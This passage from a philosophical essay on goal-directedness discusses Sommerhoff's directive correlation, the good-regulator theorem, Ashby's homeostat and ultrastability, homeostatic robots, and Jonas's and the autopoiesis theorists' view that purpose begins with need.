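This clears up the 1943 paper's confusion about purpose without feedback. A snake's strike counts as purposive under this definition if the frog's position just before the strike determines both where the frog is during the strike and where the snake's head goes. The machine that cannot detect light, but that someone sets to hit a lamp, does not qualify by itself, because moving the lamp would not change its aim. The machine and the person who aims it together qualify if the person would have aimed it differently had the lamp been elsewhere.

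Living things often act before any error occurs. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, which is ordinary negative feedback. But a thermometer in the brain shows the temperature rising with no fall beforehand, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. The feedback acts only as a reserve. A definition of purpose that required control by error would therefore leave out much of what keeps the cow warm.

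Conant and Ashby went further and called control by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". A controller that waits for an error can never prevent every error, whereas one that responds to the cause might. This is true, but a controller that responds to causes has to detect each kind of cause and respond to it correctly. The nerves in a cow's skin, for example, cannot warn it about a fever. The feedback controller in the previous section dealt with waves without any information about them.

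Because Sommerhoff's definition leaves the mechanism open, it may count too many systems as purposive. The torpedo that winches itself along a cable appears to meet the definition, since a wave that pushes it sideways also changes the direction in which the cable pulls. Some systems that merely settle into equilibrium may also meet it, and Nagel later tried to exclude these by requiring that the variables be able to vary independently.

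The definition also leaves origins open. Tugby, who groups Sommerhoff with Nagel and with Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, explains why such theorists do not appeal to a designer's intentions. They want to explain goal-directedness without presupposing goals, and an intention is itself directed to a goal.

### Degrees of directive correlation

The adjustable gun is directively correlated with boats at speeds from 0 to 7.5 metres per second. If its aim could shift by 30 metres, the top speed would double to 15 metres per second. The width of this range of speeds measures the degree of directive correlation. It corresponds to one part of tenacity, namely the size of the disturbances that a system overcomes. The rusted gun has no such range, even if it often happens to hit.

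Wallenmaier complained that Sommerhoff's definition only sorts systems into two classes. A system that copes with two values of a disturbance counts just as much as one that copes with twenty-five. He credited Nagel with suggesting that the range of values could serve as a measure, but thought this worked only for systems that never fail within their range. Physiological systems do fail. A hormone sent through the bloodstream, for example, will probably reach its target but may not. Similarly, a gun that hits nine boats out of ten at every speed up to 7.5 would strictly have no directive correlation over that range, which is absurd.

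Wallenmaier's alternative used probabilities to measure the variety of disturbances in bits, the unit of information. He multiplied the variety that reaches the controller by the controller's efficiency in cancelling the disturbances' effects. If all values of a disturbance are equally likely, perfect control over two values is 1 bit, and perfect control over twenty-five is about 4.6 bits. The measure allows for partial success and, unlike one in metres per second, can be used to compare a gun with a kidney.

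Counting bits also changes what we are measuring, because the number of bits depends on how often each disturbance occurs. The adjustable gun would score zero in a harbour where every boat travels at exactly 4 metres per second, even though its mounting would be as good as before. For a definition that rests on counterfactuals, it seems better to measure what the gun could do, as Sommerhoff's range does, and to give a separate figure for how reliably the gun does it.

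### Behaviour, learning and evolution

Sommerhoff applied the same scheme to immediate behaviour, learning and evolution. The main difference is how far back in time the coenetic variable lies. For the gunner it is a few seconds, and for an animal that has learned something it may be weeks.

*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) cites Sommerhoff's 1974 remark about rats in mazes. Once a rat has learned the way to a box of food, it will swim there if an experimenter floods the maze. Swimming uses the muscles quite differently from running, so the rat has learned more than a chain of movements. Sommerhoff concluded that when psychologists list an animal's responses, they in effect "list the goals rather than the movements".

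The flooded maze seems to involve two directive correlations. Before training, the experimenter chose where to put the food, and that choice determined both where the food is now and which route the rat takes. If the food had been in another corner, the rat would have learned another route. The flood, a few minutes ago, changed both what lies in the rat's path and how the rat moves its legs. A rat that reached the food only because it was born with a habit of turning left would have the second correlation but not the first.

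In evolution the response is an inherited trait, such as the thickness of fur in foxes that live in a region with cold winters. The region's climate thousands of generations ago is connected with the climate the foxes face today and, through the survival of better-insulated animals, with the thickness of their fur. The focal condition is that the foxes survive the year. If the region had always been warm, their fur would presumably be thinner. A fox moved to a desert cannot replace its inherited kind of coat, so this correlation belongs to the lineage over a long period, not to a single animal over a week.

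These time scales distinguish a falcon's steering from the strip of metal that regulates a rock's temperature by accident. Both are directively correlated from moment to moment. But the falcon's steering mechanism is itself a response to conditions in the distant past and would have been different if falcons had hunted different prey, whereas the strip would have been the same whatever the temperature of the spring. Sommerhoff's scheme can therefore describe the difference that history makes without requiring that anything with a goal have such a history.

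This leaves open whether natural selection itself is goal-directed. Strictly, only the fur and the climate are directively correlated, and selection produced the match between them, much as training produced the gunner's good aim. But we can also treat the whole lineage as a system that responds to changes of climate by changing its coat. The lineage then compensates for disturbances within some range, if the climate changes slowly enough and suitable variants arise.

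*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* argues that natural selection has no goal, because the environment removes organisms that do not fit without foreseeing the result, just as a sculptor's chisel does not foresee the statue. The environment does lack foresight, but this does not rule out a goal on Sommerhoff's definition, which allows a thermostat to have a goal even though it cannot foresee a warm room. Anyone who relies on the argument must hold that a goal requires something like foresight, and must then deny that thermostats have goals.

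A better reason for doubt is that it is hard to say what the focal condition would be. If it is the survival of the population, selection sometimes works against it. A variant that makes some animals graze more than their share can spread through a herd while the pasture they all depend on disappears. If the focal condition is only that fitter variants become more common, that is close to a description of selection itself, and the lineage can bring it about without matching one thing to another. So particular traits can be directively correlated with particular conditions over evolutionary time, but it doesn't follow that selection has an overall goal.

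### Regulation against a set of disturbances

The engineer Roger Conant and the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby thought Sommerhoff's scheme was the most general account of regulation available. They restated it using sets. *D* is the set of disturbances, their name for the values of the coenetic variable. *R* is the set of things the regulator can do, and *S* is the set of events in the rest of the system. *Z* is the set of all possible outcomes, and *G* is the set of good ones.

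In their example a hunter shoots at a pheasant. *D* includes the angle at which the bird comes, the hunter's posture, the wind and the light. The regulator is the hunter's brain, while *S* covers the movements of the bird and the gun, and *G* contains the outcomes in which the shot hits. Three functions connect the sets. A disturbance *d* leads to an event φ(*d*) in the system and an action ρ(*d*) by the regulator, and ψ combines these into an outcome. In ordinary function notation, *R* is a good regulator if

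ψ(ρ(*d*), φ(*d*)) is in *G* for every *d* in *D*.

For the gun on the shore, φ(*v*) is the distance 2*v* that the boat will travel, ρ(*v*) is the lead, and the outcome is the difference between them. The only good outcome is zero. The gun is a good regulator if *D* contains only speeds up to 7.5, but not if we add 8.

The word "every" replaces Sommerhoff's counterfactuals, and the question can't be answered until someone chooses *D*. The restatement is also looser than the original, because it does not require the regulator's actions to vary. If the boat is 4 metres long and *D* contains only speeds from 3 to 5, the rusted gun hits every time and counts as a good regulator, although Sommerhoff's first condition would exclude it. This makes the restatement weaker as a definition of purpose, though that may not matter to an engineer who only wants to hit the boat.

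### What the good-regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby used this framework to prove a theorem that became better known than the scheme itself. For the proof they replaced the set of good outcomes with a measure of how much the outcomes vary, the entropy

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and increases as outcomes become more varied. They called a regulator optimal if it makes *H*(*Z*) as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its actions by a mapping from *S* to *R*, so that each event in the system has one action that goes with it.

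Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. By using one response slightly more and the other slightly less, it could make the more common outcome even more common. This would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. Therefore, if an optimal regulator varies its response to an event, all the responses it uses must lead to the same outcome. We can discard all but one of them without changing the entropy, which leaves a mapping from events to responses.

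For instance, suppose slow and fast boats are equally common. The gunner always hits the fast ones, but for slow ones he tosses a coin to choose between a lead that hits and a lead that misses by 2 metres. He hits three times in four, and the entropy is about 0.81 bits. If he always uses the lead that hits, the entropy falls to zero.

The theorem therefore shows that a regulator gains nothing by acting at random, provided that its actions can depend on what is happening in the system. The title claims much more, that every good regulator must be a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that a regulator can be optimal without being a model if it is more complicated than it needs to be. They also admitted that "model" can be defined in so many ways that a suitable definition would make almost any such statement true.

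Their definition of a model is weak. It requires only that the regulator's actions be a function of the system's events. The function may treat many different events alike, so if one action suits every event, a regulator that always does the same thing counts as a model. In everyday use, a model of a boat's motion is something a person could use to work out where the boat will be in ten seconds. A list that pairs each speed with a setting of the gun meets the mathematical condition, but nobody could use it to work out the boat's position without further information.

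Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment. But their theorem concerns which action goes with which event, and it would apply equally to an animal that had inherited all the right reactions and never learned anything. It doesn't show that the animal has an internal picture of its surroundings or makes predictions.

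Judging regulation by low entropy instead of good outcomes also removes the goal from the theorem. A gun whose shells always land exactly 5 metres behind the boat produces outcomes with zero entropy, so by this measure it regulates as well as a gun that always hits.

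## Ashby: adaptation as stability and ultrastability

The good-regulator theorem does not specify a goal, but Ashby had proposed one eighteen years earlier in *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952). He took the end of an animal's behaviour to be survival, which he defined by quantities that an experimenter can measure. He then asked how a machine could become directed to such an end if nobody had arranged its parts correctly beforehand.

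### The kitten and the fire

Ashby's main example was a kitten that meets an open fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the fire, spit at it, dab at it, or crouch and stalk it like a mouse. Some of these reactions get the kitten burned, and if it sits too far away it stays cold. An experienced cat settles where it is comfortably warm, backs off when the fire flares up and moves closer when it dies down. Since no kitten is born with this behaviour, Ashby wanted to know what changes in its brain, and why the change is usually for the better.

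That required a definition of "better". Ashby rejected the idea that an adapted animal "responds correctly to a stimulus", because "correctly" could only mean what the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do. He started from *essential variables*, quantities that must stay within limits if the organism is to survive. A man can lose three inches of hair without harm, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. Essential variables are closely linked. When a rat's pulse stops, its breathing stops, its temperature falls to that of the room, and bacteria multiply in its tissues. An experimenter who knew no physiology could find these variables by displacing one quantity after another and observing which displacements have effects that soon pass and which have effects that grow until the animal has turned into something very different.

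Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. The control of blood sugar fits this definition. When the level falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. When the level rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin and the liver takes glucose back. The cat by the fire also keeps its skin temperature within limits, but does so by moving. Ashby saw no sharp boundary between the two cases. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, whereas a thirsty antelope has to find a river and a way down to it, but both are regulating the water in their blood.

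Ashby's definition of adaptation covers less than the word "purpose" does. He asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and admitted that the question was not easy to answer. He also set reproduction aside. A salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies is goal-directed by any ordinary standard, yet its essential variables all end up outside their limits. Survival is therefore only one of the ends an animal can have.

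### McDougall's guinea pig

In 1912 the psychologist William McDougall used a guinea pig to show how living behaviour differs from mechanical movement. A billiard ball, when pushed, rolls until it loses its momentum or hits a cushion. A guinea pig taken from its hole and put on the grass runs back. If it is pushed in another direction, it turns back again, and it goes round or over an obstacle, "restlessly persisting until it achieves its end or until its energy is exhausted".

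Ashby thought McDougall could hardly have chosen a clearer example of stability. A system's path is stable with respect to a chosen region of its possible states if it starts inside that region and never leaves it. Here the system is the guinea pig and the lawn, and the relevant variable is the animal's distance from its hole. The experimenter's hand increases the distance, and the system's own activity brings it back to zero.

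Stability can also account for a detour round an obstacle, even though the guinea pig may have to move away from the hole before it can approach it. A stable system need not return to equilibrium by a straight path. If a bar blocks one of a machine's moving parts, the part may have to swing further out before it can come back. Ashby thought it reasonable for an onlooker to call this foresight, and for someone who knew the machine to say that it was blindly obeying the laws of its nature.

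This reading removes McDougall's contrast, which held only for a ball on a flat table, since a ball in a bowl also rolls back. It also makes stability very common. In the 1960 edition of his book, Ashby wrote that all isolated systems whose present state determines the next one go towards equilibrium. The notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* (2025) points out that this is an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander through almost all of their possible states. Even a weaker claim would make stability too common to explain by itself what is special about a guinea pig.

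A further difficulty is that the distance to the hole is not an essential variable. If a ferret has got into the hole, a guinea pig that keeps running home is as persistent as before but is about to die. On Ashby's definition, its behaviour is stable with respect to the hole but no longer adaptive. To stay alive, the guinea pig would have to give up this behaviour when it became dangerous. Ashby's main idea was a mechanism for doing that.

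### How an ultrastable system changes itself

A thermostat works because an engineer connected it correctly. Reversing one connection would make it heat a room that was already too hot. Ashby asked what sort of thermostat could rearrange its own parts until it worked, even if somebody had assembled it at random. His answer was one with *ultrastability*, a system's capacity to change how it reacts until its variables stay within limits.

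The *main variables* of such a system are the ones an observer would normally watch, such as the kitten's distance from the fire and the temperature of its skin. How they affect each other depends on *step-functions*, quantities that stay constant for a while and then jump, as a fuse's resistance does when the fuse blows. For each set of step-function values, the main variables have a *field*, the set of paths they would follow from every possible starting point. A field contains the kind of counterfactuals that Sommerhoff's definition required. The *critical states* are the states at which a step-function jumps.

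Suppose the step-functions in a kitten's brain happen to make it walk towards anything bright. It walks towards a fire until its skin becomes painfully hot, which is a critical state. A step-function jumps, giving the kitten a different field. Perhaps it now retreats from warmth until its skin becomes too cold and a step-function jumps again. Under the next setting, it happens to approach when cool and retreat when warm, which brings it to a comfortable distance and keeps it there. It meets no more critical states, so nothing else jumps and the behaviour lasts. Ashby said the system had rejected the earlier fields, and he called the last one *terminal*.

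The system moves from one setting to another without comparing them, and keeps the first that causes no trouble. Ashby likened this to natural selection, because unstable ways of behaving eliminate themselves and stable ones remain. He also used this process to explain how a completely determinate machine can seem to change spontaneously. An observer who watches only the main variables sees a new way of behaving begin without a visible cause.

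A terminal field may still be fragile, because the search ends once the system's current path stays within the limits, even if every neighbouring path would lead out of them. Ashby relied on small random displacements to correct this. Sooner or later, one will move a system in a fragile field onto a path that leads to a critical state, which causes another change of field. The fields that survive therefore tend to be those whose paths settle well inside the limits.

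It is less clear that brains work like this. Ashby argued that if a determinate system behaves regularly in one way and later behaves regularly in another, something in it must have acted as a step-function. That seems right, but it implies little more than that learning leaves a lasting change. His substantial claims are that danger to the essential variables triggers the changes and that the changes are blind. Ashby admitted that direct evidence of step-functions in living organisms was "almost entirely lacking". He cited *Stentor* as behavioural evidence. This single-celled animal, which Russell also discussed, tries one response after another to a stream of irritating particles. But *Stentor* usually tries its responses in the same order, from mild to drastic, which looks more like an inherited routine than a blind search.

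### The homeostat

Ashby built a machine to test his reasoning. The *homeostat* has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water and picks up a voltage that depends on how far the magnet has turned from its central position. The unit converts this voltage into a current and sends it to the other three units and back to itself. The currents each unit receives pass through coils that turn its magnet, so every magnet affects every other. The positions of the four magnets are the main variables.

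Each current first passes through components that determine its direction and strength. Some settings of these components bring the magnets to rest at the centre, while others drive them to the ends of their range. Ashby put the components on four stepping switches, one for each unit, and took their values from a published table of random numbers. Each switch has 25 positions, so together they have 25⁴ = 390,625 settings. When a magnet turns about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes, and that unit's switch moves to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back. The switches are the step-functions, and deviations of about 45 degrees or more are the critical states.

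In the simplest test, Ashby connected one unit to itself. When its magnet was pushed, the unit returned it to the centre. He then reversed the connection by hand, so that any deviation grew. The magnet ran past the critical angle, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked.

He also tried this with two units. When he reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, the magnets became unstable until a switch reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 and restored stability. Before the change, pushing magnet 2 so that its recorded trace rose made the trace of magnet 1 rise too, but afterwards the same push made the trace of magnet 1 fall. The machine reached the same end by the opposite response, much as a rat that has learned to turn right for food must learn to turn left when the experimenter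 moves the food.

In another test, Ashby introduced a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. While three units were running, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until they reached a setting that kept it stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again because the new setting had depended on it.

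A controller that responded to the causes of disturbances would have needed a way to detect the fibre and a prepared reaction to it. The homeostat had neither, and could detect only that a magnet had gone too far. Ashby thought animals might adapt to surgery in a similar way. He reported that the biologist Roger Sperry had cut the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm and rejoined them crosswise. The arm's movements were badly uncoordinated at first, but improved until the monkey moved about almost normally.

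### An automatic pilot wired backwards

Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane level by moving its ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings that control roll. When the aeroplane rolls right, the automatic pilot moves the ailerons to roll it back left. In principle, a homeostat with a gyroscope could do the same job, and an observer would see little difference between them as long as an engineer had connected both devices correctly.

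If the engineer connects the ailerons in reverse, the automatic pilot responds to a small disturbance by increasing the roll. The larger roll produces a stronger response, which increases the roll further, until the aeroplane crashes. A homeostat connected the same way does the same at first. But when the deviation reaches a critical state, its step-functions change until they reach a setting that returns the aeroplane to level flight. After that, it corrects ordinary gusts like any other automatic pilot.

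Suppose the aeroplane has rolled 2 degrees and the simple controller described earlier, when correctly connected, removes half of the roll at each step. With the connections reversed, it adds half instead. The roll grows to 3 degrees, then 4.5, and reaches about 51 at the eighth step. If the homeostat's limit is 45 degrees, a switch now moves to a new setting. That setting might also be wrong, adding a fifth of the roll and taking it to about 62 degrees. The next might remove four-fifths of the roll at each step, reducing it to about 12 degrees and then 2.5.

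The comparison shows the difference between persisting in an action and persisting toward an end. A man who keeps pushing a door that opens towards him persists in an action. If he pushes, then pulls, then goes round to the back of the house, he persists toward the end of getting in. A correctly connected device does both, since repeating its usual response keeps the aeroplane level. When the ailerons are reversed, the automatic pilot repeats its usual response and can no longer keep the aeroplane level, whereas the homeostat changes its response and brings the aeroplane back to level flight.

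A definition of purpose by persistence must therefore refer to persistence toward an end. By that standard, the miswired automatic pilot isn't directed to level flight. People would still say that it is *supposed* to keep the aeroplane level, but that describes what the engineer wanted. The homeostat is harder to classify during the first eight steps, when it too is rolling the aeroplane over. Its path is identical to the automatic pilot's, and the two differ only in what they would do at 45 degrees. An observer who stopped watching at 34 degrees would have no evidence that the homeostat was directed to level flight.

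One objection is that the homeostat has the same limitation at another level. Its relay follows a fixed rule, moving the switch when a magnet has gone too far. If someone reversed that rule, so that the switch moved when the magnets were near the centre and stopped when they were far from it, the machine would reject every good setting and keep a bad one. Ashby accepted part of this. He noted that if we count the step-functions among the system's variables, the whole has a single permanent field, just like an ordinary stable system. The homeostat then differs from the automatic pilot in the range of disturbances it can withstand. Both can compensate for gusts, but only the homeostat can compensate for some faulty wiring, and even it cannot compensate for a fault in its own relay.

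### The cost of blind search

The homeostat saves its designer much work. Ashby calculated that an engineer must adjust at least a thousand quantities correctly to stabilise an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables. An ultrastable system of the same size needs only about six general specifications, for example that it has step-functions and that their critical states lie in the right places. But the system must then find the thousand values itself, which takes time.

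If trials are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the average number needed for a success is 1/*p*. Suppose a system has *n* coupled parts, each part has an even chance of reaching a suitable state on any trial, and the system is stable only if all the parts do so at once. Then *p* = (1/2)ⁿ, and the average number of trials is 2ⁿ, which is 16 for four parts and about a million for twenty.

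Ashby compared this case with two others. In one, each part must wait for the part before it to succeed, but the successful parts keep their settings. In the other, every part searches on its own and also keeps what it finds. The average numbers of trials are then much smaller:

| Number of parts | All must suit at once | One after another | Each on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3.5 |
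| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 5.7 |

At three seconds per trial, twenty parts would take about five weeks to adapt if they all had to succeed on the same trial, but two minutes if they could succeed one after another.

Real systems don't follow the 2ⁿ rule exactly, because whether one part's setting works depends on the settings of the others. So Ashby also chose the connections between variables at random and tested whether the resulting system was stable. A single variable is stable about half the time and a pair about a quarter of the time. He concluded that we should assume a large system assembled at random is unstable unless there is evidence otherwise. Battle (2014), in *Ashby’s mobile homeostat*, found a similar pattern in a simulated robot, which took longer to reach equilibrium when units were added and less time when internal connections were removed.

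The homeostat also loses its adaptation to one environment when it adapts to another, and has to start again when the first returns. A child, as Ashby remarked, does not forget two times two by learning two times three. The homeostat can find one setting that suits both environments, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of environments grows. Ashby imagined a machine that makes ten trials a second, with one chance in ten that a setting suits any given environment. It would need some 3.2 billion centuries to find a setting that suits twenty environments.

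Ashby concluded that brains must consist of many partly independent ultrastable parts and cannot work like one large homeostat. Partial independence lets each part keep its adaptation while others are still adapting. The parts cannot be completely independent, because related activities have to work together, as the tongue and the jaw do in chewing. But unrelated activities have to be kept apart. A learner driver who has not yet separated steering from changing gear may swerve towards the pavement whenever he reaches for the gear lever.

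The figures also matter for the definition of purpose. An ultrastable system is guaranteed to keep a suitable setting once it has one, but not to find one in time. The aeroplane, for example, may hit the ground after the third trial. When we say that a system compensates for a disturbance, we therefore have to specify how long it may take.

### Robots that reorganise themselves

Ashby suggested that a mobile homeostat could seek bright places if its critical states were suitably set. Battle built such a robot and described it in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. Its two units each drove one motor and were not directly connected, so each could affect the other only by moving the robot. Four photocells gave the direction and brightness of a single lamp. The essential variables were the light level and the outputs of the motor units, which must not stick at full speed. Every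 three seconds the program checked whether these were within limits and, if not, chose new connection strengths at random. Battle counted a setting as stable if it lasted for a minute.

The robot found many stable settings, but in many of them it just spun on the spot. Battle called these "degenerate", since standing still is often the easiest way to keep the light constant. In a more interesting solution, the robot drove backwards around the lamp, circling it every 6.7 seconds, and the light never fell below the minimum.

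By Ashby's definition, spinning on the spot is as adaptive as circling the lamp, even though circling looks more purposeful, because both keep the essential variables within limits. Lasting for a minute also doesn't show that the robot would find its way back after a push. When the robot strayed too far from the lamp, a separate built-in routine brought it back before the search resumed. The experiment shows that a blind search can satisfy a set of limits, but it gives little evidence of persistence toward the lamp.

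Ezequiel Di Paolo's simulated robots provide better evidence. They were inspired by the psychologist J. G. Taylor's experiments, in which a person gradually adapted to spectacles that distorted his vision. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, a small network of artificial neurons steered each robot towards lights. When a neuron's activity went outside a certain range, its connections began to change. A program that imitated evolution selected robots that could reach a series of lights while keeping their neurons within range. The robots had only normal vision during this selection.

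Di Paolo then swapped each robot's left and right light sensors. The robot became internally unstable and its connections began to change. According to his lecture slides, *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006), it eventually regained its ability to reach the lights. This is striking because nothing rewarded the robot for reaching a light after the swap, and the limits applied only to the activity of its neurons. Presumably the earlier selection had made the neurons tend to settle when the robot approached lights. That link could have failed, since the neurons might also have settled while the robot sat still or went in circles, as Battle's often did.

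Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010), in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, extended the experiment by swapping the sensors back and forth every 250 seconds over a simulated lifetime of 15,000 seconds. Their robots had only three neurons. After the first swap, the best robot kept turning and made little progress towards the light. Over the next 10,000 seconds it steadily improved with inverted vision while continuing to do well with normal vision. By the end it could reach the light in either condition, and its neurons stayed within range when the sensors were swapped. Unlike the homeostat, it kept its old adaptation while acquiring a new one.

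However, Santos and colleagues had selected their robots for this pattern. A robot scored well with inverted vision if it failed during the first half of its life and succeeded during the second. Their result shows that such a mechanism is possible, not that robots with changeable connections will generally recover. Di Paolo's result is more informative about recovery from an unfamiliar disturbance, because he did not use inverted vision when selecting his robots.

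### Who sets the limits

An ultrastable system keeps any behavior that avoids its critical states, even if that behavior is harmful. Ashby warned that if the critical states do not correspond properly to the limits of the essential variables, the system "may seek an inappropriate goal" or fail to act when it is in danger. He described a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. As a small child she had dislocated and fractured an elbow without complaint, and at the seaside she crawled over rocks until she had torn the skin from her hands and knees. Several times her mother smelled burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against a hot stove, where her position was stable because nothing made her move.

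Di Paolo objected to the idea of an essential variable. If a variable can go outside its limits without killing the animal, he asked, in what sense is it essential? Ashby would answer that there are two sets of limits, and that the critical states lie between the normal range and the point of serious harm. An animal can therefore fail repeatedly and still learn, as a kitten can when it feels pain before a fire destroys its skin.

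But the answer also means that the limits that trigger a change of behaviour differ from those that matter for survival. The girl's injury did not affect her behaviour as injury usually does. If a system's end is whatever keeps it away from its critical states, she was not failing to reach any end as she leaned on the stove. We can say that something had gone wrong only by referring to the damage to her skin, which had no influence on what she did.

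People can set a machine's critical limits. Ashby chose 45 degrees for the homeostat, and autonomy theorists complain that its goal was therefore his. He showed that an outsider can easily change such a goal. If a machine seeks bright places and someone puts a red filter over its sensor, it will seek red places instead. In another homeostat test, Ashby acted as a trainer. He pushed magnet 1, and whenever magnet 2 moved in the same direction, he forced magnet 3 past its critical angle. After two such punishments, the switches had reached a setting that made magnet 2 move the opposite way, and it continued to do so. He had given the machine a new end without altering its limits, by making one kind of response lead to a critical state.

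Ashby thought that an animal's genes set the critical limits and that natural selection had adjusted the genes. If a mutation produced a step-function that jumped shortly before an essential variable reached a dangerous value, the animal would be more likely to survive, and further mutations could add more such step-functions. This explains why the critical limits usually lie where they are useful. The definition still does not depend on history, because an experimenter can find out what will kill an animal without knowing anything about its ancestors.

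The robots are an intermediate case. Selection set up the link between their neurons and the lights, but the robots cannot die when a neuron leaves its range. The limits protect a way of behaving. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, later asked whether a habit might have an identity of its own, beyond the organism's.

The critical limits are the only ones that matter for the homeostat. Ashby could have set the relays to close at 60 degrees instead of 45, which would have given the magnets a wider range without harming the machine. But a kitten that felt no pain until its skin was already burning would be injured at its first fire, however stable its behaviour was.

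## Jonas and the autonomy theorists: purpose begins with need

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that only things with needs of their own, such as kittens, can have purposes. This rules out the homeostat, which has no such needs. He argued for this in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), an essay on the work of Wiener and his colleagues. Later writers developed the argument into autonomy theory, the view that purpose belongs to systems that must keep producing themselves or cease to exist.

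### Jonas's argument

Jonas accepted that a target-seeking torpedo steers by feedback, but he denied that this gives it a purpose. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Steering by feedback shows at most that a machine carries out a purpose, and carrying out a purpose is different from having one.
2. To have a goal, a creature must do more than sense a thing and move in response. It must also want the thing or fear it.
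3. Wants and fears arise from needs.
4. A thing has needs only if its existence depends on its own activity.
5. An organism has to keep going in order to exist, whereas a machine exists whether it is running or at rest.

A torpedo therefore has no purpose of its own, however well it steers.

A taxi ride illustrates the difference between carrying out a purpose and having one. The passenger wants to catch a train. The driver carries out that purpose but also has his own, which is to earn the fare. The taxi carries out the passenger's purpose too, but has none of its own. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds a similar idea in other continental European critics of cybernetics, who held that a goal must originate in an agent.

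This distinction doesn't settle the matter by itself. Rosenblueth and Wiener's imaginary gun carried out nobody's purpose when it followed the commanding officer's car, yet it tracked the car as closely as it would have tracked an aircraft. Jonas needed a positive account of having a purpose, and he based it on emotion, broadly understood to include hunger and fear. A cat that has just eaten may watch a mouse go by, while a hungry cat seeing the same thing chases it. On his view, hunger makes the mouse a goal, and the signals from the cat's eyes only guide the chase.

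An engineer could imitate this much with a cleaning robot that ignores its charging station when its battery is full and heads for it when the battery runs low. Jonas wrote that living things are "creatures of need". He would have answered that a robot with a flat battery is still a robot, and its owner can recharge it a year later, but a cat that runs out of energy dies.

Some organisms blur this contrast. Dried brine shrimp eggs can go for years without measurable metabolism and still hatch in salt water. Jonas could say that the egg's life is paused and must eventually resume, but then he could no longer say that an organism exists only while it is active.

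The link between needs and wants is harder to defend. Even if every want we know of belongs to a creature with needs, a creature without needs might still want something. We can imagine a person who cannot die and never gets hungry but still wants to finish a game of chess. To defend the link, Jonas relied on our experience of being alive. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) quote his conclusion that "life can only be known by life". They believe that because we experience striving ourselves, we can recognise it in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical.

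The philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward have criticised this step as anthropomorphism. The criticism seems fair, at least for bacteria. We may learn from our own case what it is like to have a purpose, but the bacterium would swim the same way whether or not it felt anything.

### A system that makes itself

Weber and Varela tried to ground need in cell biology through the concept of *autopoiesis*, or self-production, which Francisco Varela and his fellow Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana had introduced in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and set it apart from its surroundings as a distinct unit. In a cell, metabolism makes the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that metabolism requires.

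A cell keeps its form while material flows through it, and it makes and replaces its own parts, including the parts that do this work. Jonas describes organisms as things "whose existence is their own achievement". A basin with the tap running also keeps its form as water flows through it, but the water does not make the basin.

Weber and Varela derived two kinds of purpose from this. The basic one is to maintain the system's own identity. Because the system has to do that, things around it also acquire a meaning for it, as helpful or harmful. A molecule of sucrose, for example, is not food in itself but becomes food when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep going. Following Jonas, Weber and Varela did not equate the basic purpose with mere survival. A stone lasts longer than a bacterium, and Jonas had argued that if lasting were all that mattered, life need never have begun.

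Weber and Varela move very quickly from self-production to purpose, calling self-production "already and inevitably a self-affirmation". Yet in the 1970s Maturana and Varela had also defined life as self-production, and they called living systems purposeless. Huffermann (2025), in *Living is a teleologically-constituted mode of being*, argues that the original theory differs on this point from its successor, the enactive approach, according to which thinking is something living beings do in making sense of their surroundings.

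Weber and Varela acknowledge that one can describe a cell's metabolism and membrane entirely from the outside, as most biochemists do, but they think self-production creates a point of view. That may mean only that some changes would help the cell continue and others would stop it. A candle flame would then have a point of view too, because it melts the wax that feeds it and a strong draught would put it out. If they mean that the cell is concerned about its future, they need a further argument, since a network of reactions could presumably produce itself without any concern.

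### Adaptivity and precariousness

Di Paolo, who built the robots that adapted to swapped sensors, also pointed out in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) that self-production is all or nothing. A sick cell produces itself until it dies, just as a healthy one does, so self-production alone cannot explain why anything short of death is bad for it. He therefore added *adaptivity*. When an adaptive system gets close enough to the limits of survival, it distinguishes moving towards them from moving away, and acts to reverse a dangerous trend.

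Suppose a cell dies when its energy store falls to 10 units. One cell has 40 units and is losing 3 a minute, while another has 20 and is gaining 1 a minute. Both are alive, so both are equally autopoietic. But at these rates the first will die in ten minutes, while the second is becoming safer. If the first cell starts swimming towards sugar when its store reaches 25, and its losses turn into gains, it has shown adaptivity.

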